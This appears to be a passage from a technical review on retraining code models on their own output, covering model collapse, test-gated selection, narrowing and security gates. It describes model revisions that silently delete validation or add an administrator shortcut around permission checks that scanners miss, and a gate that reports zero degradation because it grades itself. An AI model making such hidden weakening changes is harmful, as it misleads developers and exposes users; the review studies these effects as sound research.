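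This assumes that the noise has no preferred direction, but low-temperature sampling has one. After five rounds at a temperature of 0.9, the secure idiom that fell from 10% to 2.4% under replacement would fall only to about 7.3% under accumulation. It would keep falling, but more and more slowly, as the original programs became a smaller part of the pool.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch on children's stories and on stories that earlier models had generated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so those were synthetic too. Replacement raised the error on held-out stories for every model, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it, at temperatures of both 1.0 and 0.3. A model that generates molecular structures showed the same contrast over eight rounds.

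Their results for image models, which generated pictures of faces, were less reassuring. Error rose even when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced old. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories. A secure idiom that appears in a few percent of programs is more like the glasses than like gender, so it might disappear too.

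### Fresh data in every round

Accumulation in that experiment kept the original data but never added to them. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse a loop in which new real data also arrive each round. Let $\alpha$ be the real share of each new batch, and suppose that the learner's error on $n$ clean samples would shrink at least as fast as $n^{-p}$. If every batch stays in the pool, then after $t$ rounds the distance between the model and the real distribution is at most a constant times

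$$t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha)}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when $p = \alpha$. The model therefore converges to the real distribution even if most of its data are synthetic. Earlier guarantees covered narrower families of models, so this is a considerable generalisation.

Convergence can be extremely slow, though. When $\alpha$ is smaller than $p$, halving the bound takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many rounds. That is 1,024 times as many with 10% real data, and about a million times as many with 5%. The bound is only an upper limit, and a real model might improve much faster, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee to a developer who plans to run five rounds.

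Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real text after the start, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. With 10% real text in each round, its output stayed varied and the model kept getting better at predicting held-out articles. The test differs from the theorem in that each round used only a new mixture of text, so earlier text affected the model only through its weights. Some of the improvement may have come from a general-purpose model learning the style of Wikipedia for the first time.

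Two of the theory's limits matter for code. It assumes that synthetic data enter the pool unselected, so it doesn't cover gates that filter the data first. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that likelihood-based training objectives, including the cross-entropy objective that language models normally use, do not directly meet its assumptions.

The loop also converges to whatever distribution the real data come from, even if that distribution has a fixed bias. For example, if 30% of the database code that developers add in each round builds its queries by concatenation, the model is guaranteed to approach 30% concatenated queries. Retained data can stop a model from drifting away from human practice, but cannot make it more secure than that practice.

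*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on each other's outputs. It finds that a model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing if the data come from a stable source. Models in these networks collapse because they learn, directly or through other models, from a source that keeps drifting.

### How long forgetting takes

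Even without retained data, sampling error may take a long time to do much damage. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, study replacement with a model that reproduces the frequencies in its data. If a word appears $\lambda$ times in the original data, the chance that it survives $k$ rounds is at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$:

| Appearances in the original data | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
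|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 18% | 2% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% | 18% |
| 200 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

An idiom that appears in 200 programs is therefore safe from sampling error for any realistic number of rounds, while one that appears in two is not. (Song and colleagues cite this work as proof that keeping some real data bounds the damage. The process it analyses keeps none, so it supports a claim about speed, not about retention.)

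Such a model takes longer still to collapse totally, to the point where it can produce only one output. In *Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by model collapse, Schaeffer and colleagues report that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of samples per round times the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of how varied it is. With 5,000 samples per round instead of 64, the lookup functions would take about 6,000 rounds instead of 80. They argue that this result, taken at face value, makes total collapse virtually no threat at present. They treat how quickly the tails disappear as a separate question.

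That distinction explains some of the disagreement about whether collapse is avoidable. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that collapse has no generally accepted definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four uses of the term: error that grows without limit, outputs that shrink to one or a few types, outputs that become uniform, and artefacts that each generation amplifies. Their theorem rules out the first. Suresh and colleagues count a model as collapsing if it is on course to lose even one word. A model that stopped using parameterised queries but otherwise wrote good code would have collapsed by that standard, even if its average error stayed bounded.

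### An imperfect verifier can be enough

Retained data limit how far a model drifts. Checking outputs can do more, because it can make each training set better than the model's unfiltered output. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues argue that selecting synthetic data with a verifier can prevent collapse, and analyse when selection works. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the result, the verification must be sufficiently effective.

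A simple model, separate from theirs, shows why there would be a threshold. Let $p$ be the share of a model's programs that are correct. A gate accepts correct programs with probability $a$ and incorrect ones with probability $b$, and retraining then spoils a fraction $e$ of the correct share. After one round,

$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-e)\,\frac{a\,p}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)}$$

When $p$, the share of correct programs, is small, each round multiplies it by about $(1-e)\,a/b$. The share falls toward zero if this factor is below 1 and settles at $\frac{(1-e)a-b}{a-b}$ if it is above 1.

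Suppose that 40% of programs are correct at first and that each round of retraining reduces that share by a fifth. Without a filter on the training data, 13% are correct after five rounds. With a filter that accepts 60% of correct programs and 50% of incorrect ones, the share falls more slowly, reaching 24% after five rounds. A filter that accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones raises the share to a stable 70%, even though it makes many mistakes.

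The model predicts that the compile gate Song and colleagues used would fail. Qwen2.5-Coder lost about 30% of its HumanEval+ score in one ungated round, so a gate would need $a/b$ above 1.4 to compensate. By round 5, about 90% of its programs passed the compile gate. If 20% of them were correct and every correct one compiled, then 87% of the incorrect ones also passed, and $a/b$ was only about 1.15. A benchmark score is a rough stand-in for the share of correct training programs, but 1.15 is well below 1.4. A good test suite rejects far more incorrect programs, so its $a/b$ might well exceed 1.4.

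### Repeated selection optimises whatever the gate prefers

Selection can steer a model towards preferred outputs as well as remove errors. Song and colleagues summarise the proof in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach and colleagues, 2024) as showing that curating data with a reward model can turn repeated retraining into an implicit form of preference optimisation. People who only pick the outputs they like can therefore end up training the model to maximise their preferences.

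The gate formula from the previous section shows how this can happen. If a gate accepts program $c$ with a fixed probability $r(c)$ and each new model copies the accepted programs exactly, then after $t$ rounds

$$p_t(c) \propto p_0(c)\,r(c)^t$$

This is also the distribution that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log r(c)] - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The left-hand term rewards programs that the gate is likely to accept, and the KL divergence penalises distance from the original model. The penalty's weight falls with every round, so the model moves steadily towards the programs with the highest acceptance probability and gradually stops producing the others.

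The earlier example of a self-gate that accepts shorter code more often shows how this could reduce security. One round cut the secure share of lookups from 70% to 61%. With the same acceptance rates, the share would be 24% after five rounds and 4% after ten. This would happen without anyone choosing insecure code, because the insecure version in this example is shorter.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the loss of diversity in an experiment that repeatedly curated images from ten categories, using simulated preferences that favoured aeroplanes. The model produced more and more aeroplanes. Mixing in real images moved its output back towards the real distribution. But when an attacker manipulated the choices, a limited amount of real data was not enough to undo the effect.

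A strict test gate behaves differently, because $r(c)$ is either 0 or 1. Under exact copying, round 1 removes all failing programs and later rounds change nothing. The programs that pass keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the gate need not reduce variety among them.

### The fresh-data test on code

Only one experiment has tried both precautions on code, and they appeared to make things worse. Song and colleagues compared three loops after five rounds:

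| | No gate | Execution filter | Execution filter and 5% fresh verified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting score retained | 36.4% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Training programs that passed an execution check | 34.6% | 89.4% | 89.8% |

The researchers conclude that a small amount of fresh data alone is not enough to prevent the decline. That may be true, but the evidence is hard to interpret because they don't say which model or benchmark these scores come from.

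Its other results don't settle the matter. No ungated model in the full tables retained exactly 36.4% of its starting score on any benchmark. StarCoder2 came closest, with 37.8% on HumanEval+ and 35.0% on MBPP+, which happen to average 36.4%. But with the compile gate, StarCoder2's average is 23.1%, not the 24.7% in the table above. The execution filter may be a different gate, so this mismatch doesn't rule StarCoder2 out.

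The execution figures, however, suggest that the three columns may describe different models. The 34.6% and 89.4% also appear in the paper's breakdown of 500 generated programs, which doesn't name the model either and reports the 89.4% for round 10, not round 5. The 89.8% matches Qwen2.5-Coder with the compile gate. If the columns do describe different models, the comparison provides no evidence about the effect of fresh data.

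If the filter accepted only programs that passed the execution check, all the accepted programs should have passed, but the reported figure is nine in ten. In both filtered loops, this pass rate equals the share of candidates that the filter accepted, which suggests that one set of figures was copied from the other.

Even if the numbers are right, they don't contradict the theorems. Each round trained on 5,000 newly selected programs, of which 250 (5%) were fresh, and the paper doesn't mention keeping data from earlier rounds. Even if all earlier data had been kept, the bound that Wang and colleagues prove would fall by only 8% between rounds 1 and 5 with 5% fresh data, since $5^{-0.05} \approx 0.92$.

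The training recipe is probably the bigger problem. These guarantees all assume a learner that does well on clean data. If the fine-tuning itself caused most of the damage, as it may have in the main experiments, adding 250 good programs could hardly have prevented it. Wang and colleagues, whose language model did benefit from 10% real text, trained for only one pass over each round's data.

The theorems' guarantees don't cover retraining for several epochs on a small, filtered batch, which is a natural way to run self-training.

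### What a check leaves unprotected

If the theory holds, a developer who combines a strong test gate with all the original data would end up with a model about as secure as the one they started with. The gate keeps the model's programs working, and the original data keep the mix of secure and insecure code near its starting point, as long as sampling favours neither. Without a gate that checks security, this argument gives no reason to expect a more secure model.

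Even that guarantee no longer holds without the original data. Both versions of the lookup function pass the tests, so sampling error and a low temperature can shift the ratio between them just as they would without testing.

Functional tests could even make the loss of a secure idiom harder to notice. A loop that filtered its code through good functional tests would keep its benchmark scores, so the developer would have no obvious reason to go back to the old weights.

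## Whether retraining on test-passing code would lose secure idioms

Retraining a model only on programs that pass their tests could make it lose secure idioms without lowering its benchmark scores. This is an inference from two effects that researchers have measured only separately. Insecure programs often pass functional tests, and models trained on their own correct answers produce less varied outputs.

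Retraining on test-passing code could change the share of secure programs through selection, if the tests accept secure and insecure programs at different rates. It could also change the share through narrowing, where training shifts a model towards whatever it already writes most often. Apart from these effects, sampling error can remove rare idioms by chance.

### Flaws that pass the tests

Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *SecureForge* that functional tests fall far short of rejecting all insecure programs, so a test gate would not protect security by itself. They wrote Python tasks around 25 common weakness classes and removed every mention of attacks. A language model, told not to test security, then wrote functional tests for each task. They used Semgrep to scan programs written by models ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

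Even when prompts asked for secure code, Semgrep flagged 23% of the programs, and 12.7% of all programs passed their tests despite being flagged. For the GPT models, this share stayed above 13% under every handwritten security prompt.

These tasks are harder than average because the team kept only those on which a model had already produced a flaw. In 22 (11%) of 203 tasks taken from real sessions with coding agents, the changes introduced at least one new flagged weakness.

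The gap can be much wider in large codebases. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, ran coding agents on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 changes to full Python repositories. One agent using GPT-5.4 met the functional criteria on 173 tasks (93.01%) but the security criteria on only 53 (28.49%). At least 120 of the 173 functionally acceptable changes were therefore insecure, and filtering only by tests would put them all into the next training set.

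### How tests could select against secure code

Let $a$ be the rate at which secure programs pass the tests and $b$ the rate for insecure ones. By the earlier formula for repeated selection, every round multiplies the odds of secure code by $a/b$ if each new model reproduces the mix of programs it trained on. Starting from a secure share $s_0$, the share after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{t}\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

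Take the invented values $a = 0.72$ and $b = 0.80$, with 60% of programs secure at first. The starting odds are 1.5, and each round multiplies them by 0.9:

| Pass rates (secure, insecure) | Start | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72%, 80% | 60% | 57% | 47% | 34% |
| 80%, 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80%, 72% | 60% | 62.5% | 72% | 81% |

In the top row, the share of programs that pass the tests rises from 75.2% to 77.3% over the ten rounds, because the model writes more of the kind that is more likely to pass. A developer who tracked only the pass rate would see a small improvement.

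#### When a safeguard costs a test

Whether $a$ is smaller than $b$ depends on what the tests check. A safeguard changes what a program does on some inputs, and a test that includes one of those inputs can count the change as an error. For example:

- A function that displays comments on a web page should escape characters such as `<` and `&`, so that a browser won't run a comment as code. A test that expects "Tom & Jerry" to come back unchanged will reject the escaped version, `Tom &amp; Jerry`.
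- A function that refuses to open files outside its own folder will fail a test that keeps its temporary files somewhere else.
- A function that raises an error on suspicious input will fail a test that expects an empty result.

Other tests can filter out code that lacks a safeguard. The surname O'Brien breaks a concatenated query but not a parameterised one. An empty or very long input can crash a C function that lacks bounds checks, and a time limit can catch a regular expression that an attacker could use to stall a server. A third group of safeguards has no effect on whether code passes. For example, a login function that accepts the right password passes whether it uses a strong or a weak hash.

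Tests that use only ordinary input will therefore tend to be neutral or to penalise safeguards, while tests with a lot of awkward input will tend to favour them. Tests written by a model add a further risk because, as Le and colleagues note, they can capture what code does instead of what it should do. If the model's code usually leaves output unescaped, its tests may require unescaped output too.

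#### What is known about the two pass rates

Functional tests can be neutral between secure and insecure code. Peng and colleagues wrote secure and insecure reference solutions for each CWEval task, and both versions pass every functional test. But experts wrote those solutions, and models make mistakes. Einstein and colleagues suspect that some tasks are harder to implement securely, which would lower $a$.

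Their figures give a rough value for $b$. If 23% of programs were insecure and 12.7% were insecure but passed, then 55% of the insecure programs passed. The tests favoured secure code if the overall pass rate was above 55% and insecure code if it was below, but the overall rate is hard to recover because the paper plots pass rates separately for each model. It would also combine different tasks, and secure and insecure programs need to be compared on the same task. Otherwise, difficult tasks that produce code that is both broken and insecure could make secure programs look better at passing tests, even if safeguards never helped with any single task.

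The same team also used an automated search to find system prompts that cut the rate of flagged programs by up to 48% and left test pass rates essentially unchanged. This result is consistent with secure programs passing tests as often as insecure ones, but it is too imprecise to rule out the invented values above. If secure programs passed 72% of the time and insecure ones 80%, cutting the insecure share from 23% to 12% would lower the overall pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points. With 2,500 programs per model, the margin of error on a change in pass rate is more than two points.

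Attempts to train models for security offer weak evidence that $a$ is lower. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind lowered a combined score for security and functionality by 14% to 54%. The score could fall because secure code fails tests, or because the training damages the model's general coding ability.

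So the sign of the selection effect is unknown, and it probably differs from one test suite and weakness class to another.

### How narrowing would entrench the common idiom

Narrowing needs no bias in the tests. Suppose that each round raises the odds of the secure idiom to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1:

$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \left(\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Odds other than 1 move further from 1. Sampling at a temperature $T$ has exactly this effect on a choice between two tokens, with $\gamma = 1/T$. Further training can also make a model more confident.

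If $\gamma = 1.2$, another invented value, five rounds raise the odds to the power $1.2^5 \approx 2.49$. An idiom that the model uses 83% of the time has odds of 4.9, which become 52, so its share rises to 98%. An idiom it uses 15% of the time falls to 1.3%.

Narrowing therefore entrenches whichever idiom is already more common, secure or not.

The minority idiom also becomes harder to recover. If 15% of the model's programs are secure, a set of 20 samples has a 96% chance of including at least one, so a developer who later added a security filter would usually have something to keep. At 1.3%, the chance is 23%.

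#### Both forces together

If a round narrows the model's output and the tests then select from it, the odds go to the power $\gamma$ and are then multiplied by $a/b$. With $\gamma = 1.2$ and $a/b = 0.9$, five rounds give:

| Secure share at the start | Selection only | Narrowing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 74% | 98% | 96% |
| 60% | 47% | 73% | 56% |
| 15% | 9% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The combination has a tipping point at odds of $(b/a)^{1/(\gamma-1)}$, which here is a secure share of 63%. Above that share, narrowing is stronger and the secure idiom takes over, while below it the secure idiom eventually disappears, even if it starts in the majority.

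When the share starts at 60%, just below the tipping point, it falls by four points in the first five rounds and by another eleven in the next five. A developer who checked security after two or three rounds could easily miss the decline.

### Which secure idioms are rare?

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has published the most widely quoted rates by weakness class. In Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models filled in missing parts of functions in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. There were 80 tasks, 20 for each of four weakness classes, and the prompts did not mention security. On average, the models chose a secure version this often:

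| Weakness class | Secure |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 87% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 12% |

In log injection, an attacker puts a line break in input such as a username so that the text after it looks like a separate log entry. An earlier edition, Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), gives nearly the same four figures.

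A vendor ran these tests and scored them with its own scanner, and it benefits from alarming results. The programs had to compile but did not have to pass functional tests. The averages seem to include many older models, because the four rates average 49%, while the eleven newest models in the report averaged 56%.

Taken at face value, these rates suggest that narrowing would strengthen parameterised queries and eliminate escaping and log cleaning. However, the average for SQL injection may not hold for Java, where programs were secure only 30% of the time overall. With equal numbers of tasks in each class, the four Java rates must add up to about 120%. If Java's cryptography rate matches the general 87%, its SQL injection rate can be at most about 33%. Narrowing would then favour concatenated queries in Java and parameterised ones elsewhere.

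#### Rates among working programs

An academic study is closer to what a test gate would see, because it counts insecure code only among programs that pass functional tests. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, took four successive models from each of three families and had each one write ten programs for every CWEval task. They then attacked the programs to see which were insecure. For the newest model in each family, the insecure share of working programs was:

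| Weakness class | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| XPath injection (CWE-643) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Slow regular expressions (CWE-1333) | 75% | 0% | 0% |
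| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 53% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 18% instead of 0% for path traversal with GPT-5.2.)

In both sources, all models rarely guard against log injection, but the results differ for cross-site scripting. Veracode attributes failures there to an architectural limitation, because a model given only one function can't determine whether a variable contains user input. That may be right for Veracode's own tasks, but in CWEval, where each task comes with a fuller description, the newer GPT and Claude models escaped their output every time. Whether the secure or the insecure idiom is rarer therefore depends on the model and even on how the task is worded.

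#### All or nothing

Cannavale and colleagues report 144 rates for twelve models and twelve weakness classes, and 128 of them are 0% or 100%. Most models seem to have settled on one way of writing each kind of code before any self-training begins.

A rate of 15% could therefore mean that a model writes the secure version 15% of the time on every task, as the narrowing calculation assumes, or that it does so every time on 15% of tasks and never on the rest. Narrowing would have little effect on the second kind of model, because its code for each task is already either always secure or never secure.

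The paper's task-level results point towards the second kind. It reports the gap between the share of tasks with at least one working program in ten attempts and the share with at least one that is also secure. The gap is 10 percentage points for GPT-5.2, or about 12 of the 119 tasks. It is 21 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30 for Llama 4 Scout. On those tasks, none of the working programs was secure, so a test gate has no secure idiom left to remove.

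The fall from 15% to 1.3% is therefore probably too pessimistic an estimate for many idioms. But training could still carry insecure habits from one task to another. A model that sanitizes its log messages on three tasks in twenty would also train on unsanitized messages from the other seventeen, and it might then stop sanitizing them on those three.

### Evidence that training on correct answers narrows a model

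In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned models on their own correct answers, generating 50 answers per problem in each round. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of problems, including MBPP, a set of programming problems.

Unlike the loops that Song and colleagues ran, this one did not ruin the models. On 500 MBPP test problems, Mistral-7B solved 176 before self-training and 179 in its best round. Llama 3 went from 221 to 224 and Llama 2 from 95 to 107. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because the team picked the best round by its test score. Still, requiring correct answers seems to work as expected in theory, at least for a few rounds. Across all the tasks, improvement levelled off or reversed slightly after four or five rounds.

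Over the same rounds, Mistral-7B's 50 answers contained fewer different word sequences, became more similar in meaning and, in mathematics, used fewer different equations. Diversity fell among correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

The decline among correct answers matters most here, because a strict gate would leave the mix of correct answers unchanged if training only copied the accepted answers. Something in the loop was therefore sharpening the model's preferences. The sampling temperature of 0.75 probably contributed. It corresponds to $\gamma = 1.33$ for a choice that depends on a single token, so the invented value of 1.2 is not extreme.

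None of these measures identifies secure idioms. If a model starts reusing the same variable names, its code becomes less varied but not less secure, and the published diversity results don't show which kind of variety disappeared.

The team also gave the earlier model up to 64 attempts at the problems that only the self-trained model had solved, and it solved nearly all of them. Self-training had mostly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already write. By the same reasoning, self-training is unlikely to produce a safeguard that the model could not already write.

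#### More attempts, fewer solutions

Reinforcement learning is another way to train a model on its own output. It adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely, without first building a dataset of accepted programs. When the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, the effect is much like fine-tuning on the programs that passed.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The trained models scored higher than the originals when $k$ was small but lower when $k$ was large.

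A hypothetical example shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. Suppose the original model solves each of ten problems in 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, but with 64 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four. Pass@1 has risen to 54%, while pass@64 has fallen to 60%.

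The original models could also already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Others argue that training can add abilities, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) does in its title. Resolving that dispute would not settle the question about secure idioms, because a model could gain new abilities on hard problems and still lose alternative ways of solving easy ones.

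#### When the tests themselves stop protecting the scores

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, and rewarded only correctness. In a single long run, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

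Shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes showed the same rise and fall. A newer method, GRPO, scores each program relative to others for the same problem. It gave better results at the end of a chain of ten runs (20.7% against 11.8%), but results still fell by about 17 percentage points from peak to finish within each run.

In Lin's interpretation, training first strengthens useful habits and then narrows the model around a few brittle patterns. If so, narrowing can eventually destroy even the model's ability to pass the tests. A developer would notice a collapse that severe, but checkpoints near the peak score are more dangerous because they may already have lost some variety while still scoring well. Lin did not report whether the code from these checkpoints was secure.

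### Models trained for tests and models released

The most useful evidence would be vulnerability rates before and after training on functional tests alone. In the closest experiments, Le and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with reinforcement learning under six reward schemes, but each scheme added a security reward to the functional one.

The experiment by Wu, Du and colleagues comes closer to answering this question. Their training combines a reward for code that a detector considers secure with a reward for staying close to the original model's program in length and structure. When they removed the security reward, the safety rate fell sharply and functionality recovered, which shows that the security reward had raised the safety rate. The experiment doesn't show how rewarding code for passing tests would affect security, because the remaining reward didn't depend on running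 the code. That reward also favours keeping the original program's structure, including any flaw in it.

Released models allow a rougher comparison. Developers have presumably relied more and more on automatic tests in training, yet the average security rate in Veracode's reports has stayed near 55% since the first one. Veracode blames the reliance on tests for this lack of progress, since secure and insecure code both "work" on typical inputs. The rate should stay flat if tests ignore security, as in the middle row of the selection table, but it should have fallen if they select strongly against secure code.

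Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap between working and secure code narrowed in two model families. In their statistical model, the gap was 21.6 percentage points smaller for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4 Turbo, and 12.9 points smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the improvement marginal and cite a figure of about 5 points, but that is roughly the change from the first model to the next in both families. The Llama models did not change significantly.

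One weakness class, out-of-bounds reads, showed the opposite trend. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never wrote working code with an out-of-bounds read, while their newest successors always did. The researchers attribute this to the newer models' tendency to use sophisticated low-level optimisations. Selection by tests would produce fast code that passes without bounds checks, but a model might also learn to write such code from any large collection of optimised C code.

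Companies change many things between releases, including the pretraining data and any security training, and they publish few details. The trends are a reason to doubt that test-based training causes a rapid, general loss of security, but they can't rule out a slow loss that other improvements have hidden.

### How this differs from model collapse

It is tempting to describe any loss of secure idioms as model collapse. The causes are different, though, and so are the remedies:

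| | Model collapse | Selection by tests | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sampling error and other errors that build up over generations | Secure programs pass the tests less often than insecure ones | Training and sampling favour what is already common |
| What is lost | Rare outputs first, then general quality | Safeguards that cost test passes, common or rare | Minority idioms, secure or not |
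| Do benchmark scores reveal it? | Late collapse yes, early collapse often not | No, they may rise | Usually not, until correct solutions also disappear |
| What prevents it | Original data, larger samples, a good verifier | Tests that don't penalise safeguards, or a security check | Original data, sampling at full temperature, fewer rounds |

A verifier that prevents collapse can also cause harmful selection, whereas original data help in all three columns. Suppose half of each round's training data consists of original programs with the starting mix of idioms. With $a/b = 0.9$, the secure share that began at 60% would settle at 57% instead of falling towards zero. With $\gamma = 1.2$, the idiom that began at 15% would settle at about 11%. If the forces are as weak as these invented values, keeping that much original data makes either one much less of a risk.

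### The missing experiment

Researchers could learn a good deal without training a model by sampling many programs from one model for the same tasks, sorting them into secure and insecure, and comparing how often each kind passes the functional tests. They would need about 440 programs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 72% and 80%, or more in practice, because programs for the same task resemble each other.

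The study should use the kind of tests that developers train on, including tests written by models. CWEval's functional tests would be a poor choice for this step because they are designed to be neutral between secure and insecure code. Attack tests can't classify a program that crashes on ordinary input, so the researchers would need to read the code of failing programs to see which idiom they use.

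The main experiment would then run at least five rounds of self-training. Its problems must include operations such as database queries, file access and logging. Competition problems that read a few numbers and print an answer would give the tests almost no safeguards to select for or against. The same starting model would go through four versions of the loop:

- It trains on programs that pass the functional tests.
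- It trains on the same number of its own programs, chosen at random.
- It trains on human-written programs for the same number of steps, as a control.
- It trains on an equal mixture of test-passing programs and original data.

After each round, every model would write many programs for a fixed set of new prompts at the same temperature. Researchers would count how many programs work, how many of the working ones survive attack tests, and how often each secure idiom appears. Following Lin's results, they should also save each model several times within each round and compare versions with similar functional scores. Otherwise, a general collapse could hide a loss of security or be mistaken for one.

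The attack tests must stay out of the training loop. Le and colleagues found that models trained under different security rewards each improved on their own reward but performed differently on hidden tests. The prompts must also be hard enough to reveal differences between models. In a pilot for *SecureCodeRL* (2026), the scanner found nothing wrong with any program, so every model got a perfect security score.

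Narrowing and selection predict different patterns. Narrowing should make common secure idioms more common and rare ones rarer, even when the programs are chosen at random. Selection should appear only in the loops with a test gate, and its direction for each weakness class should be predictable from the first step's pass rates. If log cleaning disappears from both the test-gated loop and the random one while parameterised queries spread, narrowing is the cause and better functional tests will not solve the problem. If parameterised queries decline only where tests choose the programs, the tests are causing the decline.

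## Whether a security check in the loop stops the decline

Some researchers found that revision harms security and others found that it helps, but both groups give similar advice to check each version before building on it. Shukla and colleagues recommend human review after at most three rounds. Datta and colleagues used a scanner-guided loop that raised the share of secure programs from about 71% to 79%, and they would stop revising a program once it passes.

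The simplest automatic check is a gate that scans every revision and rejects any with more findings than the version before it. If $V(P)$ is the number of findings in program $P$, the gate accepts $P_{i+1}$ only when $V(P_{i+1}) \le V(P_i)$, so $V(P_n) \le V(P_0)$ for any model, any instruction and any number of revisions. A team that uses the same scanner to reject revisions and to score the results will therefore always report zero degradation.

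The guarantee covers only the flaws that the scanner can find. When Le and colleagues tested CodeQL on labelled cases from CWEval, it caught 34% of the insecure ones and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones. In the earlier two-rate example, 3% of secure programs become insecure and 12% of insecure ones get fixed in each round, so the insecure share settles at 20%. A gate that blocked no repairs would lower that share only to about 14% if it caught 34% of the harmful revisions, but to 0.5% if it caught 98%.

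### Seven versions of the same loop

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of protection on GPT-5-Nano over ten rounds. They counted critical and high-severity flaws with Semgrep and had Claude Opus 4.5 look for latent security degradation, which scanner rules miss. The two middle columns give the share of chains that ended with more problems than they started with:

| Protection | Semgrep findings | Latent problems | Lines added and deleted |
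|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Model criticises and rewrites its own draft | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Scanner gate | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Test gate and scanner gate | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the team's own system | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The zero counts follow from the gating rule, because the gates used Semgrep, the same tool that produced the counts. The latent problems are more informative, and they did not decrease with the scanner gate, the test gate or both together.

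### Three changes that the scanner missed

Chen and colleagues give three examples, all mentioned earlier: a deleted validation function, an emptied exception handler and an administrator shortcut around the permission checks. In the lookup function, the deletion would look like this:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    validate_user_input(name)  # the revision deletes this line
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
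    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchone()
```

The placeholder still blocks SQL injection, so a scanner has nothing to report, and an attacker may have gained nothing yet. But the program now has one defence instead of two. If a later revision replaces the placeholder with concatenation, no validation will stop malicious input from reaching the database.

Chen and colleagues describe the damage from the emptied exception handler as a loss of observability, but it could be worse in some programs. If the discarded error came from a failed signature check, for example, the program might continue as though the signature were valid.

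The administrator shortcut is the only one of the three changes that clearly gives an attacker a way in. It was in a part of the program that the scanner's data-flow analysis didn't cover.

Chen and colleagues confirmed only these three of Claude's findings by hand. The latent rates therefore measure how often Claude flagged a program's defences as weakened, and nobody knows how many of those programs an attacker could exploit.

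### Does scanning make matters worse?

Chen and colleagues claim that the scanner gate increased latent degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%. Whether the data support this depends on how many chains they ran. They state that each model ran 96 chains in their cross-model experiment, but don't give the number for each kind of protection. The Semgrep rates fit 96 chains, since 11 out of 96 is 11.5% and no whole number of chains out of 48 gives that rate.

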